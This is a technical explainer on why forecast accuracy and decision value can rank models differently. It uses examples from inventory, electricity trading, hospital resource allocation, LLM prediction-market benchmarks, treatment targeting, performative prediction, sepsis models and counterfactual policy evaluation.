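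Omniprediction applies the same idea to whole models. An omnipredictor is a single model whose predictions can be transformed to suit each loss in a chosen family, and then do about as well on that loss as the best model from a given class. A hospital could train one risk model and let each department apply its own loss, instead of training a separate model for every treatment. Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model has this property if it is multicalibrated, meaning calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. The guarantee is relative to the comparison class, so if that class contains only simple models, an omnipredictor may still lead to much worse decisions than a more flexible model trained for one department's loss.

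## How often accuracy and decision value rank real forecasts differently

Several groups of researchers have scored the same real forecasts both for accuracy and by the decisions they would have led to. Almost all of them simulated the decisions on past data. The rank correlation between the two scores is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. It varied widely, from 0.83 for nine models forecasting COVID hospital admissions over three months to 0.15 for 23 language models betting on a prediction market. Much of the variation comes from differences in the decisions the forecasts were used to make.

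### Lost sales and leftover stock

*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) simulated stock control with several popular forecasting methods, using data from the M5 competition, a contest in forecasting Walmart's sales. It added up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not necessarily the best, especially with short review periods and delivery times, and for products that sell only occasionally.

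The relative costs of overstocking and understocking can determine whether the more accurate forecast is also the cheaper one to follow. Suppose a product sells nothing on four days out of five and five units on the other, and nobody can tell in advance which day that will be. A forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of 1, while a forecast of five has a mean absolute error of 4. If a leftover unit and a missed sale each cost 1, a shop that stocks the predicted amount has an average daily cost equal to the mean absolute error, so accuracy and cost rank the forecasts the same way. If a missed sale costs 10 and a leftover unit still costs 1, following the more accurate forecast of zero costs an average of 10 a day, while stocking five costs 4.

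Theodorou and colleagues' methods predicted percentiles of demand, so their simulated shops could order more than the typical day's sales. When lost sales are expensive, the order depends on a high percentile. A few busy days determine that percentile, so a method can predict ordinary days well and still estimate it badly.

Forecasting contests rarely check whether accuracy and decision value rank forecasts differently. In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2018) complained that contests measure only accuracy and bias, and ran an inventory study on data from the M3 competition.

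### Direction and order in price forecasts

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms paid for professional forecasts when, by the usual error measures, a naive model often did about as well. They compared these measures with trading profits and found only very weak relationships. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) report in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* that Leitch and Tanner studied forecasts of Treasury bill rates and found no significant correlation between profit and root mean squared error. The correlation was often positive, meaning that larger errors went with larger profits. Profit did correlate significantly with directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that got the direction of the change right.

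Judging forecasts by direction makes sense for a trader who buys before an expected rise and sells before an expected fall. The trade is the same whether the forecast rise is tiny or huge, so a forecast that exaggerates every movement has a large squared error but loses no money. A small error matters only if it changes the predicted direction. *Professional economic forecasts* applied the same test to forecasts of gross national product. Professional forecasters predicted direction better than the cheaper alternatives did, although earlier evaluations had found their errors to be little smaller.

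Directional accuracy is still only a rough guide to profit, because some movements are much larger than others. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a year of daily trading in one futures contract 5,000 times for each level of directional accuracy, choosing at random which days' forecasts were correct. With 1988 prices, forecasts that were right 60% of the time were worth an average of about $2,300 a year to a moderately cautious corn trader and about $17,600 to a soybean trader. Real forecasts that were right equally often could be worth more or less than these averages, depending on whether they got the large movements right.

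Evidence from the stock market is slightly more favorable to accuracy. *Do return prediction models add economic value?* (Cenesizoglu and Timmermann, 2012) compared a large set of models of stock returns and found that more accurate models generally led to better portfolios, but the relationship was weak. Many models had a higher squared error than a forecast that assumed a constant average return above safe assets, yet still improved portfolio decisions.

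Forecasting the order of electricity prices matters more than forecasting their level when a battery is used to buy at low prices and sell at high ones. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) simulated a 10-megawatt battery trading in Germany and Switzerland from 2020 to 2025. It measured forecast quality mainly by Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of time slots and is 1 if the forecast puts all of them in the right order. On the intraday market, trading on forecasts with a tau above roughly 0.85 to 0.95 earned up to 97–100% of the revenue possible with perfect knowledge of prices. Using yesterday's prices as the forecast gave a tau near zero and earned only 33%.

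Above the threshold, a better forecast could add little income. Most of the money was in stabilizing the grid, where each reserved megawatt earned 6.5 times as much as one used for intraday trading.

Falezza argues that the trading decision depends mainly on the order of prices, but order isn't quite enough. The simulated battery loses about 10% of the energy on each round trip, so buying a megawatt-hour at €50 and selling what is left at €52 a megawatt-hour brings in about €47, a loss of €3 before any wear on the battery. A forecast of €50 and €70 for those two slots would get the order right but still lead to the losing trade. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a forecast gets the direction of price changes right and whether it correctly predicts which price differences are large enough to trade on. Forecast errors do the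 most damage when the price difference is close to the minimum worth trading on.

Some battery studies find that profit rises with accuracy. In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), days with larger forecast errors were clearly less profitable, especially under more aggressive trading strategies. The same paper cites Serafin and Nitka (2025), who compared many day-ahead forecasting models and found only modest correlations between error and profit. These findings are compatible because the first compares days and the second compares models. Some days are hard to forecast with any model, so lower profits on days with large errors don't show which model to choose.

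### A profit score that rewards dishonest forecasts

Accuracy and profit may also rank forecasts differently because the profit score is flawed. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) analyzes a trading rule that many studies use to value electricity price forecasts. The trader picks the hours of the next day with the lowest and highest median price forecasts. The trader then offers to buy in the low-priced hour only below a high percentile of its predicted price, and to sell in the high-priced hour only above a low percentile of its predicted price. In the version Hirsch and Ziel study, either both trades go through or neither does.

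Suppose prices average €40 in the cheap hour and €80 in the expensive one, and are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of €10. The trader sets the buying limit at the forecast's 80th percentile and the selling limit at its 20th, and the battery loses no energy. If the forecaster reports the true uncertainty, the trades go through on 64% of days and earn about €30 a day for each megawatt-hour. If the forecaster dishonestly doubles the stated standard deviation, the limits are looser, so the trades go through on 91% of days and earn about €38. Exaggerating the uncertainty earns more because nearly all the extra trades make money.

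A forecaster can't expect to improve a proper score by lying. A user's loss is guaranteed to be a proper score only if the user takes the best action for each forecast, which this trader doesn't. Hirsch and Ziel also examine a battery run by an optimizer that does. A forecaster can't expect to raise the battery's profits by lying, but lying may not lower them either, since quite different forecasts can lead to the same trades. Such profits may therefore distinguish only weakly between good and mediocre forecasts.

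### Sharing out scarce hospital resources

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, compared research teams' forecasts of COVID hospital admissions in every US state. They imagined an official dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the states two weeks ahead. The best plan under a forecast gives every state the same predicted chance of having enough. The forecast's allocation score is the unmet need that results from following that plan, minus the part that no plan could have prevented, which makes it a kind of regret.

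The accuracy measure was the weighted interval score, which favors narrow prediction intervals and penalizes those that miss the outcome. This score is itself an average of losses from decisions like the shopkeeper's, with one place to supply, no fixed total, and a wide range of costs for ordering too much or too little.

For January 3, 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, the two scores ranked ten models very differently, with a rank correlation of about 0.33. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score but ranked eighth on allocation, with 1,358 units of avoidable unmet need. CU-select ranked first on allocation, with 669 units, although its forecasts were too low in most places. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the truth in many states, but following them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

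CU-select's errors did less harm because they were mostly in the same direction. In a small example from Gerding and colleagues, a forecast gives two regions average needs of 1 and 4, and the best way to divide 10 units is 2 and 8. A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 leads to the same division because the plan depends on the relative needs. The first forecast could therefore be half as high as it should be in both regions without changing the plan, but an accuracy score that adds up the errors region by region would penalize this shared error in full.

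The allocation score also depends on the amount of stock. Suppose the regions turn out to need 1 and 10. With 10 units, the plan leaves 2 needs unmet when a perfect plan would have left 1, so the score is 1. With 5 units, the plan sends 1 and 4 and leaves 6 unmet, but no plan could have done better, so the score is 0. Before and after the Omicron wave, when 15,000 units were more than enough, all the models had low scores. Scores were highest when total need was close to the supply, as it often was in Sierra Leone.

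Over 13 weeks, the disagreement mostly averaged out. Nine models submitted forecasts every week, and the rank correlation between their average accuracy and allocation scores was 0.83. The same four models took the top four places on both scores, though in a different order. An official choosing by accuracy would have picked JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, which came fourth on allocation with an average of 526 units of avoidable unmet need. An ensemble of the teams' forecasts came first on allocation, with an average of 389 units, and second on accuracy.

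Neither ranking shows how little most of the models would have helped. A forecast is useful only if it improves on what the official would otherwise use. Dividing the stock by census population, with no forecast, left an average of 464 units of avoidable unmet need, and only the ensemble left less.

### Prophet Arena

Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of about 50%. To make money, a forecaster needs information that the price doesn't already reflect.

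In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested language models in this setting with a benchmark called Prophet Arena. It covers 1,367 events on the Kalshi exchange that ended before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. An event can include many yes/no questions, such as whether a given team will win a championship, and the benchmark has 72,136 questions in total. For each event, the models received the same news sources and current prices, and gave a probability for each question. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made less than three hours before an event ended, when the latest news matters more than reasoning.

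They calculated Brier scores and also simulated a bettor who spends $1 on every question. The bettor buys Yes if the model's probability is above the price and No if it is below. The average return is the amount that comes back per dollar, so anything below 1 is a loss. These are some of the results, with ranks among the 23 models (some of them the same model with different reasoning settings) and the market price:

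| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Average return | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.188 | 4 | 0.869 | 19 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | 0.959 | 5 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 20 | 0.805 | 24 |
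| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

All of them lost money. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, yet it lost less than Grok-4, which came sixth on accuracy. The rank correlation between Brier score and return is 0.15 across all 23 models, but 0.7 across the five shown in Yang and colleagues' main table.

The models could see the prices, which helps explain the difference. A model that copied every price would have a Brier score of 0.187, better than all but two of the models, without knowing anything of its own. If it moved each price up or down slightly at random, its Brier score would hardly change, but its bets would be random guesses. (The market's own return in the table means little, because a forecaster who agrees with the price has no reason to bet either way.)

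Yang and colleagues give an example in which the less accurate forecast makes money and the more accurate one loses it. An event has a true probability of 0.6, and the price is 0.5. One model predicts 0.45 and another predicts 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are

$$0.6\,(0.45-1)^2+0.4\,(0.45)^2=0.2625,\qquad 0.6\,(0.9-1)^2+0.4\,(0.9)^2=0.33.$$

The forecast of 0.45 has the lower score, which means it is more accurate. But it is below the price of 0.5, so the bettor buys No. No wins with probability 0.4, so the bettor loses an average of 0.10 per contract. The forecast of 0.9 is much too high, but it is correctly above the price, so the bettor buys Yes. Yes wins with probability 0.6, so the bettor gains an average of 0.10 per contract.

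The result depends on the betting rule, which ignores how far the forecast is from the price. Yang and colleagues also work out the best bets for more cautious people. For someone with logarithmic utility, who minds losing half their money as much as they enjoy doubling it, the best plan is to put a share of the dollar equal to the forecast $p$ on Yes and the rest on No. With the forecast of 0.45, this bettor ends up with $0.90 if the event happens and $1.10 if it doesn't. With the forecast of 0.9, the amounts are $1.80 and $0.20. Over many such bets, the bettor loses about 2.5% of their money per bet by following the first forecast and about 25% by following the second, so the more accurate forecast is now the better one to follow.

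This agreement is no accident. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what actually happened and the market gave it $q$, the bettor's money grows by a factor of $p/q$, and

$$\log\frac{p}{q}=(-\log q)-(-\log p).$$

The right side is the market's log loss minus the forecaster's. On a shared set of questions, the market's log loss is the same for every forecaster, so this bettor's results rank forecasters in the order of their log loss. The rank correlation between accuracy and betting results for Prophet Arena's forecasts could therefore be 0.15 or 1, depending on the accuracy measure and how the bettor sizes the bets.

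A model's forecasts can also compete with those of other models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about 3,000 past questions from another exchange, Polymarket, without showing them news or prices. On questions settled after the first half of 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. The six models also tended to go wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 between their squared errors. A second model adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes, however accurate it is. A less accurate model can add more if its errors are independent and unbiased. Even if its squared error is 50% higher than the first model's, averaging the two forecasts gives a squared error more than a third lower than the first model's alone.

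### Disagreement from too little data

Some of the disagreement in Prophet Arena is probably noise, which can lower the correlation between two rankings even if the underlying qualities agree. The ten best Brier scores lie within 0.009 of each other, so chance can change their order. Returns are even noisier. A dollar spent on a contract priced at 2 cents pays $50 if it wins, and Yang and colleagues note that models earned little or nothing on most events and a great deal on a few. Claude Opus 4.1's return of 0.982 has a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.093, which includes the returns of half the other models.

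Yang and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average gain by its volatility. Its rank correlation with the Brier score is higher, at 0.38. But the ratio is hard to interpret when everyone is losing, because greater volatility then improves the ratio for the same average loss.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object to measuring forecasting skill by profit because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. They point to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six language models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket.

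Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prefer to subtract a forecaster's Brier score from the market's. They calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 settled questions, and that detecting half that advantage requires about four times as many. This score shows whether a model is more accurate than the market price, but on a shared set of questions it ranks models exactly as the Brier score does. It therefore can't show that a forecast of 0.9 would have made money when one of 0.45 lost it.

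A simple check for noise is to split the events into two random halves and rank the models by return in each. If the two rankings barely agree, a low correlation between return and Brier score is weak evidence about whether accuracy matters.

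## When the outcome depends on the decision

A $1 bet on a football game doesn't change who wins, and one more driver barely changes how long a route takes. An evaluator can therefore use the past outcome to calculate how any other decision would have turned out. But medical treatment is meant to change the outcome, and a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment they received. Scoring decisions as if the outcome were fixed can favor the wrong ones, even with a decision-based score such as net benefit.

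### Risk and treatment effect

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients of type X, 100 of type Y, and 100 doses of a drug that prevents strokes.

| | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Strokes prevented per dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type X | 60% | 58% | 0.02 |
| Type Y | 20% | 5% | 0.15 |

A model perfectly predicts each patient's risk of stroke without the drug. If the clinic treats the patients at highest risk, all the doses go to type X patients and prevent 2 strokes. Giving them to type Y patients would prevent 15. The clinic needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's risk with and without the drug, but the model predicts only the risk without it.

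Net benefit doesn't reveal the mistake. If an evaluator calculates it from the outcomes of untreated patients, at a threshold of 20%, treating type X has a net benefit of 0.25 and treating type Y has a net benefit of 0. The formula counts every treated patient who would otherwise have a stroke as a full benefit, as if the drug always worked equally well. But the drug would prevent a stroke in only 2 of the 60 type X patients who would have one without it. The harm from a miss, $M$, is therefore much smaller for type X than for type Y, and using a single threshold for both types doesn't account for this difference.

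Ranking by risk works well if the drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A 25% cut would prevent 0.15 strokes per dose in type X and 0.05 in type Y, so the clinic would be right to treat type X. However, *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) plotted treatment effect against baseline risk in five datasets and found that the relationship varied by domain.

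Companies that want to keep customers from leaving usually predict which ones are most likely to leave and send them an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, questioned this practice using two randomized field experiments, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A membership organization in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a wireless company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used random forests to estimate how much the offer changed each customer's chance of leaving, given the customer's past behavior. Targeting customers by this estimate instead of by their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

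Ascarza simulated both targeting rules on the data from the experiments; the companies did not run them side by side (Grewal 2019, *Ascarza's “Retention Futility”*). Random assignment makes such a simulation credible, as explained below. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* provides some direct evidence from two field experiments. Its training loss is based on the extra profit from contacting each customer, after the cost of the offer, and led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did.

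An offer can also drive customers away. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* reports a randomized study of 65,000 cell phone users in South America, in which encouraging customers to switch plans raised the share who left from 6% to 10%. Ascarza suggests that the contact made some of them notice how much they were spending. A perfect prediction of who will leave doesn't identify the customers who would leave because of the offer.

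Effects are harder to estimate than risks, which is the drawback of targeting by effect. The treatment effect for patients of type X is only 2 percentage points, but with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, its standard error is about 7 points, compared with about 5 for the untreated risk. This may be why targeting by predicted effect had mixed success in the five-dataset comparison, where its results on several datasets were statistically hard to distinguish from those of targeting by risk. In a simulation in the same paper, ranking people by estimates of their own effects, rather than by effects predicted from their characteristics, did better than ranking by risk even when the estimates were biased. A real program could not do this in advance because such estimates use outcomes that have not yet been observed.

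### Harmful models that still look accurate

Once people start acting on a model's predictions, the outcomes change, and so does the model's measured accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that accuracy can improve because the model is harming patients.

One example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them because the side effects are severe. It decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit while still treating those who don't.

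Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 60% of whom survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumors, of whom 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. A model trained on the hospital's records, in which everyone got radiotherapy, predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. These predictions are perfectly calibrated. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

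| | Before deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Both accuracy scores improve even though twenty more patients die within six months. The model already predicted worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumors. Withdrawing their treatment makes their outcomes even worse, so the two groups are easier to tell apart.

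Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it makes a group's outcomes worse than under the earlier treatment policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. A model can be both, and they suggest this could happen in small cell lung cancer, where some prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with poor prospects from futile treatment. In their simulations, some models were both harmful and self-fulfilling even without extreme treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

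A model's measured accuracy can fall because the decisions based on it worked. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and treats none of them. It then uses a risk model to identify the high-risk group and gives them a drug that lowers their risk to 10%. Expected heart attacks fall from 50 to 20, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because the two groups now have the same risk. If the hospital withdrew any model whose accuracy dropped, it would stop using this one despite the benefit to patients.

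A change in AUC can still be informative for someone who knows the earlier policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every case for two groups of patients, assuming that the hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
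| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their models use many features, so the table is more a guide to what can go wrong than a practical test.

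Suppose a model is calibrated on historical data and a hospital then uses it to choose treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that the model stays calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment stays the same or the change makes no difference to the outcome. The prediction for each group equals the old frequency of the outcome, so if it also equals the new frequency, the frequency hasn't changed. A model that stays calibrated has therefore not improved anyone's outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model loses its calibration because it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 20% survive. But the heart attack model also loses its calibration, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether a model is helping or harming patients.

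The theorem covers a single deployment of a model that predicts what happens under the old policy. A model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment could stay correct when the policy changes. To find out whether a deployed model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The results also reflect whether caregivers follow the model's advice.

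### Performative prediction

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the effects of this retraining when predictions are performative, meaning that they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

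Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on its own data,

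$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

so retraining on that data would return the same model. The difference is that stability compares models on one fixed set of data, while optimality compares each model on the data that it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the probability of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the probability to 74%. Retraining gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the probability to 74.8%, and further rounds approach 75%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it equals the probability it produces. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875.

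A forecast of 83.3% heads minimizes the expected Brier score, at 0.1833, even though it is overconfident and the probability it produces is only 76.7%. The higher forecast makes heads more likely, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can therefore improve its score by influencing the outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't change too sharply when the model changes. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. They also give conditions under which stable models are close to optimal ones, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise treats a stable model as a good approximation to an optimal one under certain assumptions. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn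 that stable models can have a much higher performative risk than optimal ones, and they develop methods for minimizing that risk directly.

A model can be both stable and optimal and still be harmful if the loss measures only accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, retraining changes the predictions to 60% and 20%. The hospital makes the same treatment decisions as before, so the new predictions are perfectly calibrated and stable. Their Brier score is 0.20, and no other predictions can score better as long as the hospital keeps its 50% cutoff, so the harmful model is also optimal. If the loss were the number of deaths, the optimal model would have to lead the hospital to keep treating patients with fast-growing tumors.

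### Predictions made after treatment has begun

Decisions can also distort a test of accuracy when they are recorded in the data that a model uses. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. A doctor who suspects it may order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test well before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders go into the patient's record, and a model that uses the record can then give a high risk score because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

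Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked for this in the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. They scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of its later predictions:

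| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model's alerts were accurate mostly after doctors had already begun to act, when the alerts could add little. Earlier predictions are also based on less data, which may explain part of the fall in AUC.

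Newer models do much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 of the Epic model at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation counted only predictions made before there were signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, leaving out predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics lowered AUC slightly or not at all, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under one definition, counting only predictions made before the first lactate test lowered AUC to 0.75.

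The definition of sepsis also affects whether a prediction comes in time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 three hours ahead could therefore be accurate but too late to change treatment. Even an early, accurate alert helps only if it leads to better treatment, which none of these accuracy tests measured.

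### Estimating what other decisions would have done

Evaluating a rule for choosing treatments requires knowing how patients would have done under the rule when their doctors chose a different treatment. The most direct way to find out is a randomized trial. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the average outcome among patients whose treatment matched the rule, weighted so that they represent all patients, estimates how everyone would do under it. One trial can therefore test many rules, including ones devised later, as in Ascarza's simulations.

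Without a trial, an evaluator can sometimes correct for the way people made past decisions. Suppose doctors in the stroke example saw 1,000 patients of each type and gave the drug to 80% of type X, who seemed to need it most, and to 50% of type Y.

| Type and treatment | Patients | Strokes | Chance of this treatment | Weight | Weighted strokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, drug | 800 | 464 | 80% | 1.25 | 580 |
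| X, no drug | 200 | 120 | 20% | 5 | 600 |
| Y, drug | 500 | 25 | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| Y, no drug | 500 | 100 | 50% | 2 | 200 |

A simple comparison makes the drug look harmful. Strokes occurred in 38% of the patients who took it and 31% of those who didn't, because more of the patients who took it were of the high-risk type. Looking only at patients whose treatment matched a rule isn't enough either. For the rule "drug for type Y only," 145 of the 700 matching patients (21%) had strokes, but this group has too few type X patients.

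Inverse-probability weighting fixes the mix by dividing each outcome by the chance that the patient would get that treatment. Only a fifth of type X patients went without the drug, so each of them stands for five. If $d(x)$ is the treatment that a rule chooses for a patient with features $x$, $a_i$ the treatment that patient $i$ really got, $y_i$ the outcome, and $e(a\mid x)$ the chance of treatment $a$, the estimated average outcome under the rule is

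$$\hat V(d)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,a_i=d(x_i)}\frac{y_i}{e(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

This gives $(600+50)/2000=32.5\%$ for "drug for type Y only" and $(580+200)/2000=39\%$ for "drug for type X only." Both are the true values, and they lead to the correct decision, which is to treat type Y.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that the recorded treatment produces, and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome.
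- Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared (ignorability).
- Every treatment that the rule might choose had some chance of being used for patients like these (overlap).

Ignorability is the hardest to defend. Suppose doctors withheld the drug from the type X patients who looked healthiest, for reasons they didn't write down, and these 200 patients had 80 strokes instead of the 120 that typical patients would have had. The estimate for "drug for type Y only" would then be 22.5% instead of 32.5%, and the error would not be detectable from the records. Weak overlap makes the estimate unstable. If only two of the 1,000 type X patients had gone without the drug, each would count as 500 people, and one stroke more or less would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. A randomized trial avoids both problems because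 the researchers set each patient's chance of getting the drug.

Training a model on decisions has the same problem of missing data. The methods described earlier, such as SPO+, need the cost of every possible plan for each past case, but a navigation company may know only how long each driver's chosen route took. In *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024) adapt decision-focused learning to this kind of data. They estimate the cost of other plans with a model of costs, a form of inverse-probability weighting, or a combination called doubly robust estimation. The combined method starts from the model's predictions and uses weighting to correct for its errors on the recorded decisions. They then use the estimates in place of the missing costs, including in a version of SPO+.

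Linear costs, where a trip's time is the sum of the times on its roads, make this easier because routes share roads. Suppose a trip takes road A or B, then road C or D. Under the same conditions, trips average 20 minutes by A and C, 25 by A and D, and 18 by B and C. Switching from C to D adds 5 minutes, so the route by B and D should take 23, even if nobody has driven it. Overlap therefore requires only that drivers have tried enough different routes to work out the times for the rest. As with the medical records, the drivers' choices must not depend on unrecorded facts that also affect travel times.

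If the costs have no such structure, each record shows the result of one action and little about the others. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (Tan and Frazier, 2024) explains why training on squared error can then do badly. Whether someone clicks on an ad may depend mostly on who they are and only a little on which ad they see. A model with limited flexibility can lower its squared error most by predicting which people click often, but the company needs to know which ad to show.

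Tan and Frazier's loss compares pairs of past cases with similar features and different actions. It penalizes the model for predicting the wrong order of the two rewards, more heavily when the rewards were further apart. Differences between people mostly cancel out within a pair, which leaves the effect of the action. Models trained with this loss chose better actions than models trained on squared error, both on a health care benchmark and on a set of Yahoo news recommendations. But the outputs of a model trained with this loss no longer work as predictions of the reward itself.

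### Language models that build risk models

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for predictive models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether that code allows for the effects of past decisions. In one of its three settings, a child-welfare hotline decides which reports to investigate based on each child's risk if nobody intervenes. After an investigation, some children in the records got services that may have lowered their risk of another report. A model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes could therefore rate similar children as low-risk and lead the hotline to screen out the children it could help most.

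Zhang and Coston collected 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other two settings were choosing patients for a care-management program and people for job training. The code passed if it used a suitable method to estimate the outcome without intervention, such as training only on people who hadn't received one, or inverse-probability weighting. These are the pass rates for the models tested in August 2026 and for newer ones from September:

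| Information in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General task and data only | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| General task and data only | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plus how the intervention affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plus how the intervention affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
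| Full statement of the target, assumption and method | Both | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

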